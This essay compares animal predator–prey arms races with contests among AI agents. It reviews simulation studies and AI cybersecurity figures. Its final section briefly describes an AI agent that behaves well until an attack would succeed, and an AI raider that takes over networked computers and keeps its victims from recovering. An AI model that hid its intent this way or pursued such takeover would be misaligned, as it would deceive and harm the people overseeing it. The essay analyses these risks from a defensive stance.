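Suppose a thick shell uses 2 units of a snail's resources and a strong claw uses 2 units of a crab's. When both animals have these, the crab takes an average of 4 units from the snail. If both disarm, that average could fall, stay the same or rise.

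| | Crab takes from snail | Snail's total loss | Crab's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thick shell, strong claw | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Thin shell, weak claw, smaller catch | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Thin shell, weak claw, same catch | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Thin shell, weak claw, larger catch | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The snail and the crab both do better by disarming only if the catch afterwards is between 2 and 6. Below 2 the crab does better keeping its claw, and above 6 the snail does better keeping its shell. This range narrows as the shell and claw become less of a burden. A less burdensome defence is therefore less likely to lock both sides into a wasteful contest, because they would gain less by ending it.

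Prey may still waste resources competing with each other. Dawkins notes that a gazelle may need to outrun the slowest member of its herd more than it needs to outrun the cheetah. If a cheetah caught one gazelle a week however fast the herd was, speed would only decide which gazelle died. Like the trees, the gazelles could then all be slower without losing any more of the herd. Real cheetahs often fail, so speed probably also reduces the number of gazelles that die, but some defences may only move the danger to other prey nearby.

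### Fish that lost their armour

Dawkins expects gazelles' legs to become shorter if predators become rare, because long, thin legs take energy to build and break easily. The threespine stickleback, a small fish, is a real example of a lineage reducing a defence. In the sea, most sticklebacks have a row of about 33 bony plates along each side, which helps protect them from predatory fish and birds. After the last ice age, sticklebacks from the sea colonised many lakes and streams, where populations repeatedly lost most of their plates. Many freshwater populations now have fewer than ten on each side.

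The main gene involved is *Ectodysplasin*, or *Eda*. Fish with two copies of its "low" version usually have few plates. *Natural Selection on a Major Armor Gene in Threespine Stickleback* (Barrett, Rogers and Schluter, 2008) reports that this version has repeatedly replaced the other completely after sea sticklebacks colonised fresh water.

The change can be very fast. *Freshwater Colonization, Adaptation, and Genomic Divergence in Threespine Stickleback* (Aguirre, Reid and colleagues, 2022) describes sticklebacks in three Alaskan lakes. Two of the lakes received about 3,000 fish each from a population that lives in the sea and breeds in fresh water, and similar fish colonised the third naturally. Of 344 gene variants that help sticklebacks live in fresh water, about 40 per cent rose from near zero to a frequency of about 50 per cent within eight years. These variants affect many traits besides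 armour, but fish with few armour plates also became more common.

Selection could work this quickly because the variants already existed in the sea population. Sea-run sticklebacks sometimes breed with freshwater ones and carry freshwater variants back to the sea, where they stay rare. Each fish carries only a few of these variants, but selection and interbreeding bring them together again when a population settles in a lake. Many of the variants are more than a million years old. A species without existing variants like these would have to wait for new mutations.

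It is less certain that sticklebacks lose their plates because armour is a burden. Rodríguez-Ramírez, Hiltbrunner and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular mechanisms of Eda-mediated adaptation to freshwater in threespine stickleback*, write that the cause of the selection is still unclear. *Eda* also affects schooling and the sense organs that fish use to detect movement in the water, and fish inherit it together with two genes that may affect immunity. Selection on any of these traits could reduce armour as a side effect.

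*Genetics of adaptation* describes a more direct test, which compared sticklebacks in ponds with and without trout. After a generation, the absence of trout favoured less armour. Early in life, however, selection favoured shorter spines in both kinds of pond, and more strongly in those with trout. One possible reason is that insects, the main predators of young sticklebacks, kill more of the heavily armoured ones. If so, having less armour protects young fish better against insects and is not simply a loss of defence.

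### Armour that came back

Sticklebacks can also regain their armour. In Lake Washington, Seattle, the share of sticklebacks with a complete row of plates rose from 6 per cent in 1968–69 to 40 per cent in 1976 and 49 per cent in 2005, according to Kitano, Bolnick and colleagues in *Reverse Evolution of Armor Plates in Threespine Stickleback*. They calculate that fully plated fish must have had 58 to 72 per cent higher fitness than low-plated ones until 1976 to explain the first rise. An advantage of 1 to 3 per cent was enough to explain the slower rise after that.

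Fully plated fish can swim into the lake from the sea through a ship canal, but far too few do so to explain the change. To produce it without selection, migrants would have had to make up about 15 per cent of the lake's sticklebacks in each generation up to 1976. Kitano and colleagues estimated from genetic data that the share was below 0.2 per cent.

Kitano and colleagues think the likely cause of the change was a clean-up of the lake in the late 1960s. Before the clean-up, a white disk lowered into the water disappeared from view at a depth of 1 to 2 metres. By 1976 it was visible down to 6 or 7 metres. In the team's model, the clearer water let cutthroat trout, which hunt by sight, search eight times as much of the lake. The number of trout had not increased. The timing fits, but the team has no direct evidence that clearer water caused the change.

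The fish have continued to evolve. In the data published with *Inferring the strength of directional selection on armor plates in Lake Washington stickleback*, Kitano and Yamasaki (2026) report that fully plated fish were more common in 2022 than in 2005, and more common than their model had predicted. According to the National Institute of Genetics' *Evolving fish in an urban lake*, complete plates raised survival by several percentage points, and selection seems to have strengthened between 2016 and 2022.

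Something similar happened to sticklebacks' pelvic spines, which make the fish harder for trout to swallow. Haines, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Threespine Stickleback Defensive Traits following the Stocking of Brook Trout*, studied two lakes in Québec that originally had no predatory fish but were stocked with trout between the early 1970s and 1991.

| Lake | Sticklebacks without pelvic spines, 1980–81 | Sticklebacks without pelvic spines, 2021–23 |
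|---|---|---|
| Lac Croche | 36 of 38 | 3 of 71 |
| Lac Rond | 79 of 82 | 3 of 9 |

In Lac Croche, complete rows of plates also became much more common. Trout may not be the only cause, since anglers probably introduced two other kinds of fish as live bait. The trout had been in the lakes for several years before the earlier survey, so spines could already have started to return.

In Lake Washington and both Québec lakes, a few well-armoured fish were still present when selection began to favour armour. Kitano and colleagues suggest that a population without such fish might die out before a useful mutation appeared. Sticklebacks can therefore lose most of their armour and later regain it, but a population that loses every copy of the genes for armour is at greater risk of extinction.

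Stickleback armour may also be unusually easy to change, because differences in a single gene, *Eda*, account for about three quarters of the variation in plate number among Lake Washington sticklebacks. A defence that depends on many genes with small effects would probably take longer to lose and much longer to rebuild.

### Replacing one defence with another

Most of the sticklebacks that lost their plates had moved to places with different enemies. Animals that still face strong predators may be able to drop one defence only if they have another. The shell-less molluscs that Vermeij describes, for example, tend to be fast or poisonous. Cowries, which are sea snails, may be partway through a similar change. They have strong shells but often cover them with soft tissue, and Vermeij cites evidence that some have acid-producing cells that may deter fish.

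These molluscs were evidently not locked into having a shell, but they may still be locked into having some defence. Living species can't settle this, because any lineage that lost its shell without gaining another defence may have died out. Nor is it clear that the new defences took less energy than a shell. A squid doesn't have to carry a heavy shell, but it needs a lot of muscle to swim fast.

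### Do elaborate defences make extinction more likely?

A defence may harm a lineage in ways that only appear over millions of years. Vermeij observed that elaborate skeletons tend to replace plain ones, and that mass extinctions then remove most of the elaborate forms. Brachiopods, trilobites and molluscs often had simple skeletons early in the Cambrian, while those of the Permian (299 to 252 million years ago) were often highly ornamented. After the mass extinction that ended the Permian, fossils are simple again, and by the Cretaceous many are bizarre. Extinctions among plankton have also mainly removed elaborate forms.

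This doesn't show that defences make lineages fragile, because an elaborate skeleton isn't always a strong one. Vermeij considered the loosely or irregularly coiled shells of some of the strangest Cretaceous ammonites easy to break. He also found that the powerful predators and well-armed prey of the Mesozoic marine revolution persisted through later extinctions, including the one at the end of the Cretaceous. If strong defences were the main weakness, these prey should have been among the first to die out.

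Later evidence concerns body size, which is also a passive defence. Vermeij and Roopnarine report that many groups of mammals have evolved larger bodies, and that the larger members have tended to die out sooner. Over roughly the past five million years, large molluscs in temperate seas were also more likely to die out than smaller ones that fed in the same way. But large animals usually need more food and have smaller populations, so their greater risk may have little to do with defence. The studies don't isolate the effect of armour or poison.

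Selection could favour a defence even if it made extinction more likely. Alexander (1987), in *The Biology of Moral Systems*, stresses that natural selection favours individuals and families that reproduce more than others, and that the survival of the species is a side effect.

Suppose a heavy shell lets a snail leave 2 per cent more young but halves the species' chance of surviving a disaster that comes once in 50 million years. Heavy-shelled snails would go from 1 to 99 per cent of the population in about 460 generations. The disaster would almost certainly come too late to stop them.

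### Arms races in a growing economy

Attack and defence may take more resources than they once did without leaving animals worse off than their ancestors. Vermeij and Roopnarine argue that a growing supply of resources allowed even enemies to improve at the same time. Chemical evidence suggests that seawater has contained nearly seven times as much phosphate since the start of the Cretaceous as it did from the Cambrian to the Jurassic. This nutrient limits how much food marine algae can produce. On land, plants and their fungi sped up the chemical breakdown of rock about a hundredfold, which released more minerals.

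Suppose an animal gets 100 units of food and puts 20 into defence, leaving 80 for everything else. Its descendants get 200 units and put 60 into defence. Defence now takes 30% of their food instead of 20%, but they have 140 units left for everything else.

However, the descendants might do better still if they and their enemies both put less into the contest. With 200 units of food and only 20 used on defence, they would have 180 left. A growing food supply can help them sustain the contest, but the contest still wastes food.

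Vermeij and Roopnarine's stronger argument is that animals helped to increase the food supply. Burrowers bring buried nutrients back to the surface of the sea floor, and animals that travel fast and far carry nutrients between habitats. Burrowing and speed can both be defences, so the contest with predators may have produced some of the extra food. Suppose that without the contest, the descendants would have had only 150 units of food and put 20 into defence. They would have had 130 left, less than the 140 they have with the contest.

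The evidence shows that resources increased, and arms races may have contributed, but it doesn't show how much. Vermeij and Roopnarine themselves think that outside events, such as a warming climate and movements of the Earth's crust, started the main periods of growth. Animals then added to that growth.

### How arms races end

Emlen's *Animal Weapons* describes weapons so large that it seems surprising their owners can carry them, including huge tusks, and argues that the biology of animal arms races also applies to human weapons. But most of these animal weapons are for fighting rivals of the same species, so the contests are more like those between trees than those between crabs and snails. Two males with smaller tusks could settle the same dispute using less material.

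Trade-offs usually stop such growth, as they do in the model by Rosenzweig and his colleagues. Alexander gives the example of a male bird's bright feathers. Brighter ones may attract more mates, but beyond some point they bring so much danger from predators or take so much energy that selection no longer favours them.

Writing during the Cold War, Alexander looked for natural precedents for ending the human arms race. He found four outcomes that might look like an ending:

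- One or both sides die out.
- One side wins in a particular place, and a new contest begins with other competitors.
- The two sides deter each other for a time.
- Two competitors join forces against a third.

Extinction is the only permanent end to an arms race in nature, so Alexander concluded that nature offers no acceptable precedent for a lasting, worldwide solution. He also thought that humans lack the usual limits on escalation. Other animals can't put everything into a contest because they must also cope with hunger, disease and predators, but humans have reduced these dangers so much that their main remaining enemies are other humans.

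However, permanent and worldwide peace is a very demanding standard. The sticklebacks evolved reduced armour because they moved to places where large predatory fish were less of a threat, not because they defeated their predators or reached a balance with them. The reduced armour lasted for thousands of years in many lakes, but it depended on conditions the fish didn't control. In the Québec lakes, spines became common again within about 50 years of the first trout arriving.

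## Experiments in which programs evolve against each other

Programmers can run the same contest between programs many times and change one rule at a time, whereas nobody can rerun the history of a lake with armour that takes fewer resources to grow. To directly test the hope that good defence makes predation fail, an experimenter would reduce the resources that defence requires, change nothing else and count how many programs still live by attacking. Nobody seems to have published such a test. The closest experiment changed the strength of attacks instead, and others show how arms races between programs unfold.

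### Digital Red Queen

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, had a language model write programs that fight each other in Core War, a programming game from 1984. The programs, called warriors, share the memory of a simulated computer, a ring of 8,000 cells that hold one instruction each. The computer runs one instruction from each warrior in turn. A warrior can overwrite any cell, including its opponent's code. If it writes a "DAT" instruction in the cell that an opponent's process is about to execute, that process stops. Each warrior begins with one process but can start more, and it dies when it has none left. Some warriors scatter DATs through the memory, some copy themselves to many places, and some search for the opponent's code before attacking.

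The method works in rounds:

1. A warrior written by a person starts the list of opponents.
2. The language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes new warriors or modifies existing ones.
3. Each candidate fights the warriors on the list, all in the same memory. The team averages its score over 20 battles with random starting positions.
4. The search keeps the best candidate of each type, defined by how many processes it starts and how much memory it uses. The model then modifies one of these, and the new version goes through the same test.
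5. At the end of the round, the best candidate joins the list, and the next round begins.

At every moment of a battle, the surviving warriors share that moment's points equally. If one of two warriors dies halfway through a battle worth two points, it gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. Warriors therefore gain both by surviving and by killing.

In a preliminary experiment, the team ran a single round of evolution against each of 294 human-written warriors. Before evolution, a warrior from the language model beat 1.7 per cent of them on average. Afterwards, 89 per cent of the human-written warriors lost to at least one evolved warrior, but a single evolved warrior beat or drew with only 28 per cent on average. Most evolved warriors had specialised in beating the one opponent they trained on.

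The main experiment consisted of 96 runs, each starting with a different human-written warrior. The runs produced 1,920 collections of candidates, or 20 rounds per run. The team then tested the winners against 317 unfamiliar human-written warriors. Winners from later rounds beat or drew with more of them. One winner that the team highlighted beat 80 per cent and drew with another 4 per cent.

Winners from different runs also came to behave more alike, as measured by their scores against each human-written warrior, though their code stayed as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this to how insects and mammals evolved eyes separately. But the convergence was weak and only visible across many runs. On the fitted curve, behaviour changes as much between rounds 1 and 10 as it would between 10 and 100.

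Behaviour also changed more slowly as each run went on, though the method partly guarantees this because each new winner makes up a smaller share of the next warrior's opponents. The share falls from half for the first evolved winner to a tenth for the ninth.

Some winners formed cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Training new warriors against up to ten earlier winners, instead of only the latest, produced 77 per cent fewer cycles. A warrior that has to beat only the latest winner can lose the ability to beat older ones. Whether an arms race produces lasting improvement or cycles may therefore depend on how long old opponents remain in the competition.

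### What Core War leaves out

In Digital Red Queen, each new warrior adapts to its predecessors, which do not change in response, so the process is not strictly coevolution. Kumar and colleagues suggest letting many warriors evolve at once in later experiments.

Core War also has no way for a warrior to earn points by doing useful work, so the experiment can't show whether better defence would make attackers switch to something else.

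Running many processes is a strong defence in the game because an opponent has to stop all of them, and the warriors that started many processes tended to score best. But each warrior gets only one instruction per turn, so a warrior with 100 processes runs each of them a hundredth as often as it would run a single process. The team could have reduced this slowdown by giving extra processes extra turns, but it did not try this.

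Sakana AI argues in *Digital Red Queen*, a shorter account of the project, that AI systems will inevitably compete as people deploy more of them, and that such experiments could help people prepare. Clark (2026) goes further in *Import AI 440* and expects the world to look a lot like Core War, with millions of AI agents competing in areas from cybersecurity to economics. The experiment supports the narrower claim that language models can drive an arms race between programs, but it is weak evidence about an economy, where an agent can often earn more by working than by attacking.

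### Digital prey that learned to look

*Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* (Wagner, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) describes an older experiment in Avida, software in which programs copy themselves with random mutations. The programs moved around a grid and got the food they needed to reproduce either by foraging or by hunting other programs. A mutation could add an instruction for attacking, and a successful attacker received a tenth of the food its victim had eaten.

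The team ran 30 trials with predators and 30 without, each for about 19,500 generations of prey. Prey that evolved with predators used information from their senses in 9.4 per cent of their actions, compared with 5.0 per cent for prey that evolved without them. Making the environment more complicated by adding obstacles to the grid had no detectable effect on how much prey used their senses.

The prey tried many combinations of moving and turning, and 27 of the 30 populations settled on a way of moving that prey without predators never used. When the team removed the predators, prey moved about 15 per cent less early in the trials and 21 per cent less at the end, which is not the clear increase in fleeing that an arms race in speed would have produced. Yet the rate of successful attacks on prey fell by about a third over the trials. Wagner and colleagues call this succession of new behaviours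 a "strategy chase". Thicker snail shells are a poor model for it, because a program can change its behaviour in many more useful ways than a snail can change its shell.

The new defences also helped the prey find food. In worlds without predators, prey that had evolved with predators usually outcompeted prey that had not. Blinding them to food lowered their fitness by about 10 per cent, but had almost no effect on the other prey. Eyes that evolve partly to spot predators can thus be useful enough in other ways to be worth having, which is rarely true of armour.

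Wagner and colleagues did not vary the penalty for sensing. They also made attacks fail whenever the number of prey fell below 700, which kept predators from wiping out the prey. The lower rate of successful attacks does not show that predators became rarer.

### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The agents learned rather than evolved, through a training algorithm that adjusted them to do more of what had brought reward. Hiders gained a point whenever all of them were out of sight and lost one whenever a seeker saw any of them. Seekers received the opposite score. Before each chase, the hiders had time to prepare while the seekers could not move.

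| Games played so far, roughly | New strategy |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase, and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters |
| 110 million | Hiders move the ramps far away and lock them in place |
| 380 million | Seekers climb onto a box from a locked ramp and "surf" the box to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes they aren't using |

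The team had expected locked ramps to end the contest, but agents got past this defence by box surfing. This was possible only because the simulation let agents push themselves along while standing on the box they were holding, a detail of the rules that nobody had considered.

The last defence did not restore the hiders' reward, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock every box. Defence in this game mostly takes time, so a longer preparation period would have made it easier, but Baker and colleagues don't report varying the period's length. Such an experiment could have shown attacks failing more often, but not attackers becoming rarer, because the seekers' role and number were fixed.

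The length of the arms race depended on the environment. All six strategies appeared with random walls, but only two or four appeared without walls. Baker and colleagues think the game probably has no seventh strategy, so this arms race probably ended because the players had no useful new strategies left to find, though both sides were still playing.

In a variation, hiders had to protect food from seekers. The hiders pushed the seekers into a corner during the preparation period and walled them in, rather than building a fort around the food as the team had expected. Training agents to defend something can teach them to attack first when that is easier than guarding it.

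### Weaker attacks became rarer

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg et al., 2025) comes closest to a direct test. The agents are small neural networks that live on a grid and reproduce by making mutated copies of themselves. Nobody rewards them for any particular behaviour. The largest worlds held more than 60,000 agents. Agents can collect food or kill other agents and eat what the victims leave behind, so attackers don't have to kill to eat.

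An agent has at most 10 health points. In the standard version, an attack takes all 10. The team also tried attacks that took 5 or 2.5 points, with four runs of each version. When it halved the damage, agents attacked much less often, and each attack killed fewer victims. The population grew, and agents spent more time looking for food. Halving it again had little effect.

Halving the damage is roughly like doubling every agent's health, or giving them all the same free armour. The result supports the first steps of the hope, since defence lowered the return on attack and agents turned to foraging. But agents could not drop the armour to save energy or evolve a stronger blow. Attack recovers in nature mainly in these two ways, so the experiment did not test the hardest part of the question, which is whether attack would recover.

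The team also had agents start life with 1 health point instead of 5 and heal more slowly. The agents attacked less often, perhaps because the young had to spend their time feeding. A standard attack kills even a fully healthy agent in one blow, so this experiment doesn't test weaker defence either.

In worlds of 512 by 512 cells, agents that could see used 1.5 per cent of their actions to attack, compared with 4.5 per cent for blind agents, but they killed about twice as many victims per attack. The choosier crabs in the bay also attacked less often and with more success.

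### Language models under selection

In other experiments, language models write the strategies, and a simulation copies the successful ones. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The design comes from *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025). In each round, two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

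Retaliation is a good defence in this game. Over 1,000 rounds, a player that always defects gets 1,004 points against an opponent that stops cooperating after the first round, while two players that always cooperate get 3,000 each.

Zúñiga Bolívar started with 12 players and let successful types replace others until only one type remained. The table gives the range of results for 12 combinations of model and prompt. In the version with errors, each move had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed.

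| Starting players | Aggressive takeovers expected by chance | Without errors | With errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of each type | 33% | 2–27% | 14–40% |
| 8 aggressive, 2 of each other type | 67% | 12–65% | 52–77% |

Without errors, aggression always did worse than chance. With errors, it did about as well as chance in many cases, probably because players retaliated against cooperators who had defected by accident. A defence that mistakes also trigger is less useful, even if it takes few resources. Zúñiga Bolívar used the same point values throughout, so the results don't show what happens when players lose fewer points by retaliating.

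In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind Digital Red Queen, studied two groups of language-model agents, Blue and Red. Each group followed a list of written rules, which another language model revised over 30 generations. In one world, agents gathered materials for building projects and could attack or steal. When the team scored Red only on its own results, Red evolved to build. Red became hostile only when the team rewarded it for the gap between its score and Blue's, so that harming Blue was rewarded in itself.

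Even then, Red trailed a fixed set of cooperative rules by an average of 0.27 points. The researchers next cut the success rate of lone attacks from 25 to 5 per cent, while attacks with an ally nearby succeeded 60 per cent of the time. Red's average deficit grew to 0.66. Blue gained this protection without having to change its rules. But the researchers report scores instead of the number of attacks, so it is unclear whether Red attacked less often or just failed more often.

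In their other game, agents could contribute to a shared pool or punish those who didn't. A punisher gave up 0.3 units to take 1 unit from its target. Red began as free-riders, and its score rose until it matched Blue's, apparently because it evolved to contribute enough to avoid punishment. When the team instead rewarded Red only for lowering Blue's score, Red kept that score low throughout. Punishment that takes little from the punisher can make an opponent more cooperative if it is rewarded for its own score, but may not stop one rewarded only for doing harm.

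*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) varies how much a punished agent loses, and finds that heavier penalties limit the spread of one of its strategies. A test of defence that takes few resources would instead vary how much the punisher gives up to punish.

*Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) uses a mathematical model in which agents on a grid copy each other's strategies, and varies how much an attack reduces the attacker's payoff. When the reduction is small, attackers persist. When it is large enough, agents that defend and don't attack take over almost the whole grid, because defenders next to each other do better than isolated attackers and spread into their places. In the earlier game between predators and prey, attacks were just as common when the reduction was larger, because more prey went undefended. The outcome can therefore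 depend as much on which agents meet as on how much attacking and defending reduce their payoffs.

### The experiment that would settle more

The world that Bejjani and colleagues built would be good for a direct test, because its agents can already choose between foraging and attacking. It would need two new inherited traits, armour and attack strength, both of which use energy all the time. Researchers would then run many copies of the world that differ only in how much energy a unit of armour uses.

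Each version should run once with attack strength fixed and once with attack strength free to evolve. If attacks become rarer in both cases when armour takes fewer resources, the result would support the hope that easier defence reduces attacks even when attackers can adapt. If attacks become rarer only when their strength is fixed, the arms race cancels the benefit of easier defence. The simple game of attack and defence predicts that halving the resources needed for armour will halve the share of prey that predators attack, without ending attacks.

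Armour that uses less food also leaves agents with more energy, which could mislead the researchers. If armour uses 10 of an agent's 100 units of food and a new version uses 2, the agent can put the 8 units it saves into offspring, so there will be more agents to attack. A control world should keep the old armour but give each armoured agent 8 extra units of food. Comparing the two worlds would then separate the effect of armour that needs less food from the effect of having more to eat.

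The researchers should record the number of attacks, the share that succeed, the food that agents get from victims, and the number of offspring that attackers and foragers have. They should also measure the total energy agents put into armour and weapons, since attacks could become rare even as agents use more energy to keep them rare. A single count at the end could be misleading, because the populations may keep changing. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), a simulated population of 512 users kept fluctuating instead of settling on one type of AI assistant. In *PopuLoRA* (2026), models that set problems and models that solved them took turns in the lead.

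A version with language models could use the building world of Kumar, Singh and colleagues, with a new action that protects an agent's materials but takes up some of its turns. The researchers would vary how many turns this action takes and score each group only on what it ends up with, so that groups gain from stealing but not from harm for its own sake. They would also need to test several models, because any defence could look successful against a model that never attacks. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), only GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked other agents.

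## Which parts of the analogy carry over to AI agents

The hope that good defence will make predation fail applies to AI only if agents under selection behave like predators and prey in the ways that matter. AI agents differ from animals in many ways, some of which help defenders, some of which help attackers, and a few of which could end the contest.

### Earlier lessons for human security

Biologists compared animal arms races with human security long before AI agents existed. Vermeij wrote *Evolution and Escalation* (1987) for historians as well as biologists. He thought the fossil record held sobering lessons about the futility of arms races between nations. This fits his account of predators and prey, in which both grow stronger but neither eliminates the other.

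The marine ecologist Rafe Sagarin wanted governments to learn from how organisms protect themselves. In 2008 he and Terence Taylor edited *Natural Security*, a collection to which Vermeij contributed. Sagarin argued that organisms survive without predicting every threat or removing every risk. They adapt quickly, often through many parts that, like immune cells, detect and respond to trouble without central orders. His advice was about living with enemies, which he did not expect defence to eliminate.

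In online discussions of AI risk, people have used foxes and rabbits to think about the balance between offence and defence. Some argue that defenders usually restore the balance, because they have spare resources and a reason to use them. Others reply that this works only if the balance shifts more slowly than each side can adapt. After a large and sudden shift, one side may win before the other responds. They also expect extreme outcomes in small, simple environments, such as a sealed jar of plants and insects, because the losers have nowhere to hide.

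### Copying, foresight and a change of work

A snail passes a better shell only to its descendants, so even a useful shell can take hundreds of generations to spread. By contrast, a programmer who fixes a flaw can send the fix to every user on the same day, at almost no cost per copy.

Copying fixes quickly helps defenders in two ways. If every agent gets the same fix, an attacker can't switch to another agent with the same flaw, whereas copepods can switch to dinoflagellates when diatoms grow thick shells. Automatic updates also reach owners who wouldn't have protected themselves. In the attack–defence game, attacks never stop because undefended prey spread whenever attacks become rare. Automatic updates can prevent undefended agents from spreading in this way.

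Attackers can copy software as easily as defenders can, so one person can write an attack tool that thousands run. The tool works as soon as someone runs it, whereas a fix has to work on each machine without breaking anything else. Copying therefore helps defenders only if fixes arrive before attacks do.

Agents and their builders can also plan ahead. A company can prepare for an attack that nobody has yet made, whereas the sticklebacks of Québec could not keep their spines in case someone later stocked their lake with trout. A company can also replace a whole defence at once, while a lineage has to survive every intermediate step between the old defence and the new one.

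Planning also helps attackers. An agent could predict that an attack would fail today, behave well, and wait until one would succeed. A low number of attacks could then mean either that attacking isn't worthwhile or that attackers are waiting, so it is weaker evidence of safety than it would be among foxes.

AI agents can switch strategies much more easily than animals can, because an owner can move an agent from fraud to bookkeeping by changing its instructions. This supports the premise that lower returns make predatory strategies rarer. But the switch is just as easy to reverse. A lineage of crabs that gave up hunting would probably lose its strong claws, whereas the bookkeeping agent keeps its abilities and could attack again as soon as someone finds a new flaw. Defenders therefore can't relax just because attacks have become rare.

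### Agents that can strike back and bargain

An AI model that can find a flaw in its owner's software can also find one in a stranger's, so research on defence also improves attack. This differs from the arms race between snails and crabs, because a snail can't use its shell to attack crabs. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that in autumn 2026 hackers used AI frameworks that other people had designed for testing defences.

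If two AI agents can both attack and defend, their contest is more like the one between forest trees competing for light than the one between crabs and the snails they eat. Both agents would save resources if both spent less, so a wasteful contest is more likely, but both would also gain from agreeing to stop. A victim can also strike back, which may deter an attacker or lead it to strike first and hard enough that the victim can't respond.

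Agents can also make agreements and ask someone else to enforce them, which no snail can do. In the arithmetic at the start, an attack is worthwhile when *pV* − *c* > *w*. With a chance *q* that the attacker gets caught and then loses *F*, the condition becomes

*pV* − *c* − *qF* > *w*.

With *V* = 10, *c* = 2, *w* = 2 and a success rate of one half, an attack earns 3 on average without enforcement. If authorities catch one attacker in ten and take 20 from it, the average falls to 1, which is less than the 2 the attacker could earn by doing something else. Half of all attacks still succeed, so enforcement can deter attackers even where defences are weak.

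This supports the hope, but the penalty has to fall on whoever decides to attack. If authorities delete one copy of an agent and its owner starts another, *F* is close to zero. Enforcement also fails if nobody can tell whose agent attacked, or if the owner lives where the authorities can't reach.

### Backups and shared weaknesses

The life–dinner principle assumes that a caught rabbit loses everything, but an agent whose owner restores it from an hour-old backup loses only an hour of work. Victims with good backups are therefore under weaker selection than rabbits to defend themselves. Backups also reduce what an attacker can gain by destroying data or holding it to ransom, but they don't recover stolen money or make stolen secrets secret again.

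The attacker's situation changes more. A fox can make only a limited number of chases and can get hurt, while a program can try again at once. An attack is worth making when its chance of success is above (*c* + *w*)/*V*, which is 40 per cent in the example. If each attempt takes a hundredth of the resources and time, *c* and *w* each fall from 2 to 0.02, and the threshold falls to 0.4 per cent. A defence that stopped 99 attacks in 100 would then no longer deter attackers. This is one of the strongest reasons to doubt that the hope applies to AI.

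Copying an agent also copies its weaknesses. Suppose an attacker has to spend 50 units to find a flaw and takes 10 from each agent it exploits. If 100 agents each have a different flaw, the attacker loses 40 on each. If all 100 are copies of the same agent, the attacker spends 50 once and takes 1,000 in total.

The same fix also protects all 100. If it reaches 96 of them before the attack does, the attacker earns only 40 from the remaining four and loses money. Identical agents are therefore safer than varied ones when fixes spread faster than attacks, but in much greater danger when they don't. Sagarin's preference for many separate parts makes the most sense when fixes are slower.

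### Contests without a second round

Vermeij and Roopnarine found that most animals survive a new enemy because they have a refuge, and that most of the clear exceptions come from islands and lakes. A network on which any agent can reach any other is like an island. People can create refuges by keeping backups offline or by connecting fewer machines to the internet.

If an attack destroys every copy and every backup, no victim is left to learn from it. An attacker that controlled most computing power could also prevent its victims from returning. The arms race would then end instead of escalating forever.

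Foxes also depend on rabbits. When rabbits become rare, foxes starve, and the rabbits can recover. An AI aggressor that wants computers, energy or money may have no further use for its victim once it has taken them. If it can keep using what it takes, a shortage of victims doesn't weaken it, so it escapes the main limit on natural predators. Suppose a raider begins with 10 of the 1,000 computers on a network, and each computer it holds captures another one every month. After six months the raider has 640, and it has grown stronger as victims became rarer. Some attackers do need their victims to survive, such as fraudsters who depend on a steady supply of customers with money.

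### More flaws, and a steady share that attackers use

Cybersecurity is the best available test of these ideas because attackers and defenders both now use AI, and there are counts of some of the results. These counts mostly cover people using AI, not AI lineages evolving by themselves, so they are better evidence about how attack and defence work than about selection.

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software flaws published in 2026 by 13 November. Another count reached 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes the discovery of most of the flaws to searches with AI. The share that attackers have exploited has stayed near 1.4 per cent.

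At a steady 1.4 per cent of published flaws, the number exploited would have risen from about 670 in 2025 to about 1,400 by mid-November 2026, because many more flaws were published. But the share is hard to interpret. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws, does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, because more organisations can now issue the catalogue numbers given to published flaws. AI searches may also turn up many minor flaws that no attacker would want, so the share could stay the same even as attackers exploited a growing proportion of the serious ones.

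The share also doesn't measure how many attacks succeed or how many attackers there are. One exploited flaw may harm a single company or thousands. Palaeontologists have a similar problem with drill holes, whose frequency can rise even when drilling predators kill no more prey.

### The gap between finding and fixing

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives partners access to one of its strongest models so that they can find flaws before attackers do. By 2 November it had produced 37,966 findings. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Anthropic's public register marked 217 as fixed. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers, the people who look after open-source software. Patrick Garrity calculates in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*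 (2026) that the project added 11,813 findings but only 15 fixes in the eight weeks before 2 November.

The true gap is smaller. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites Anthropic's own dashboard, which shows that maintainers have published fixes for 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic has reported to them, or about 12 per cent. These figures exclude repairs that companies make to their own products using the model. Both critics and defenders of the project have interests here, since VulnCheck sells data about flaws and Cornelißen runs his own, smaller AI search for them.

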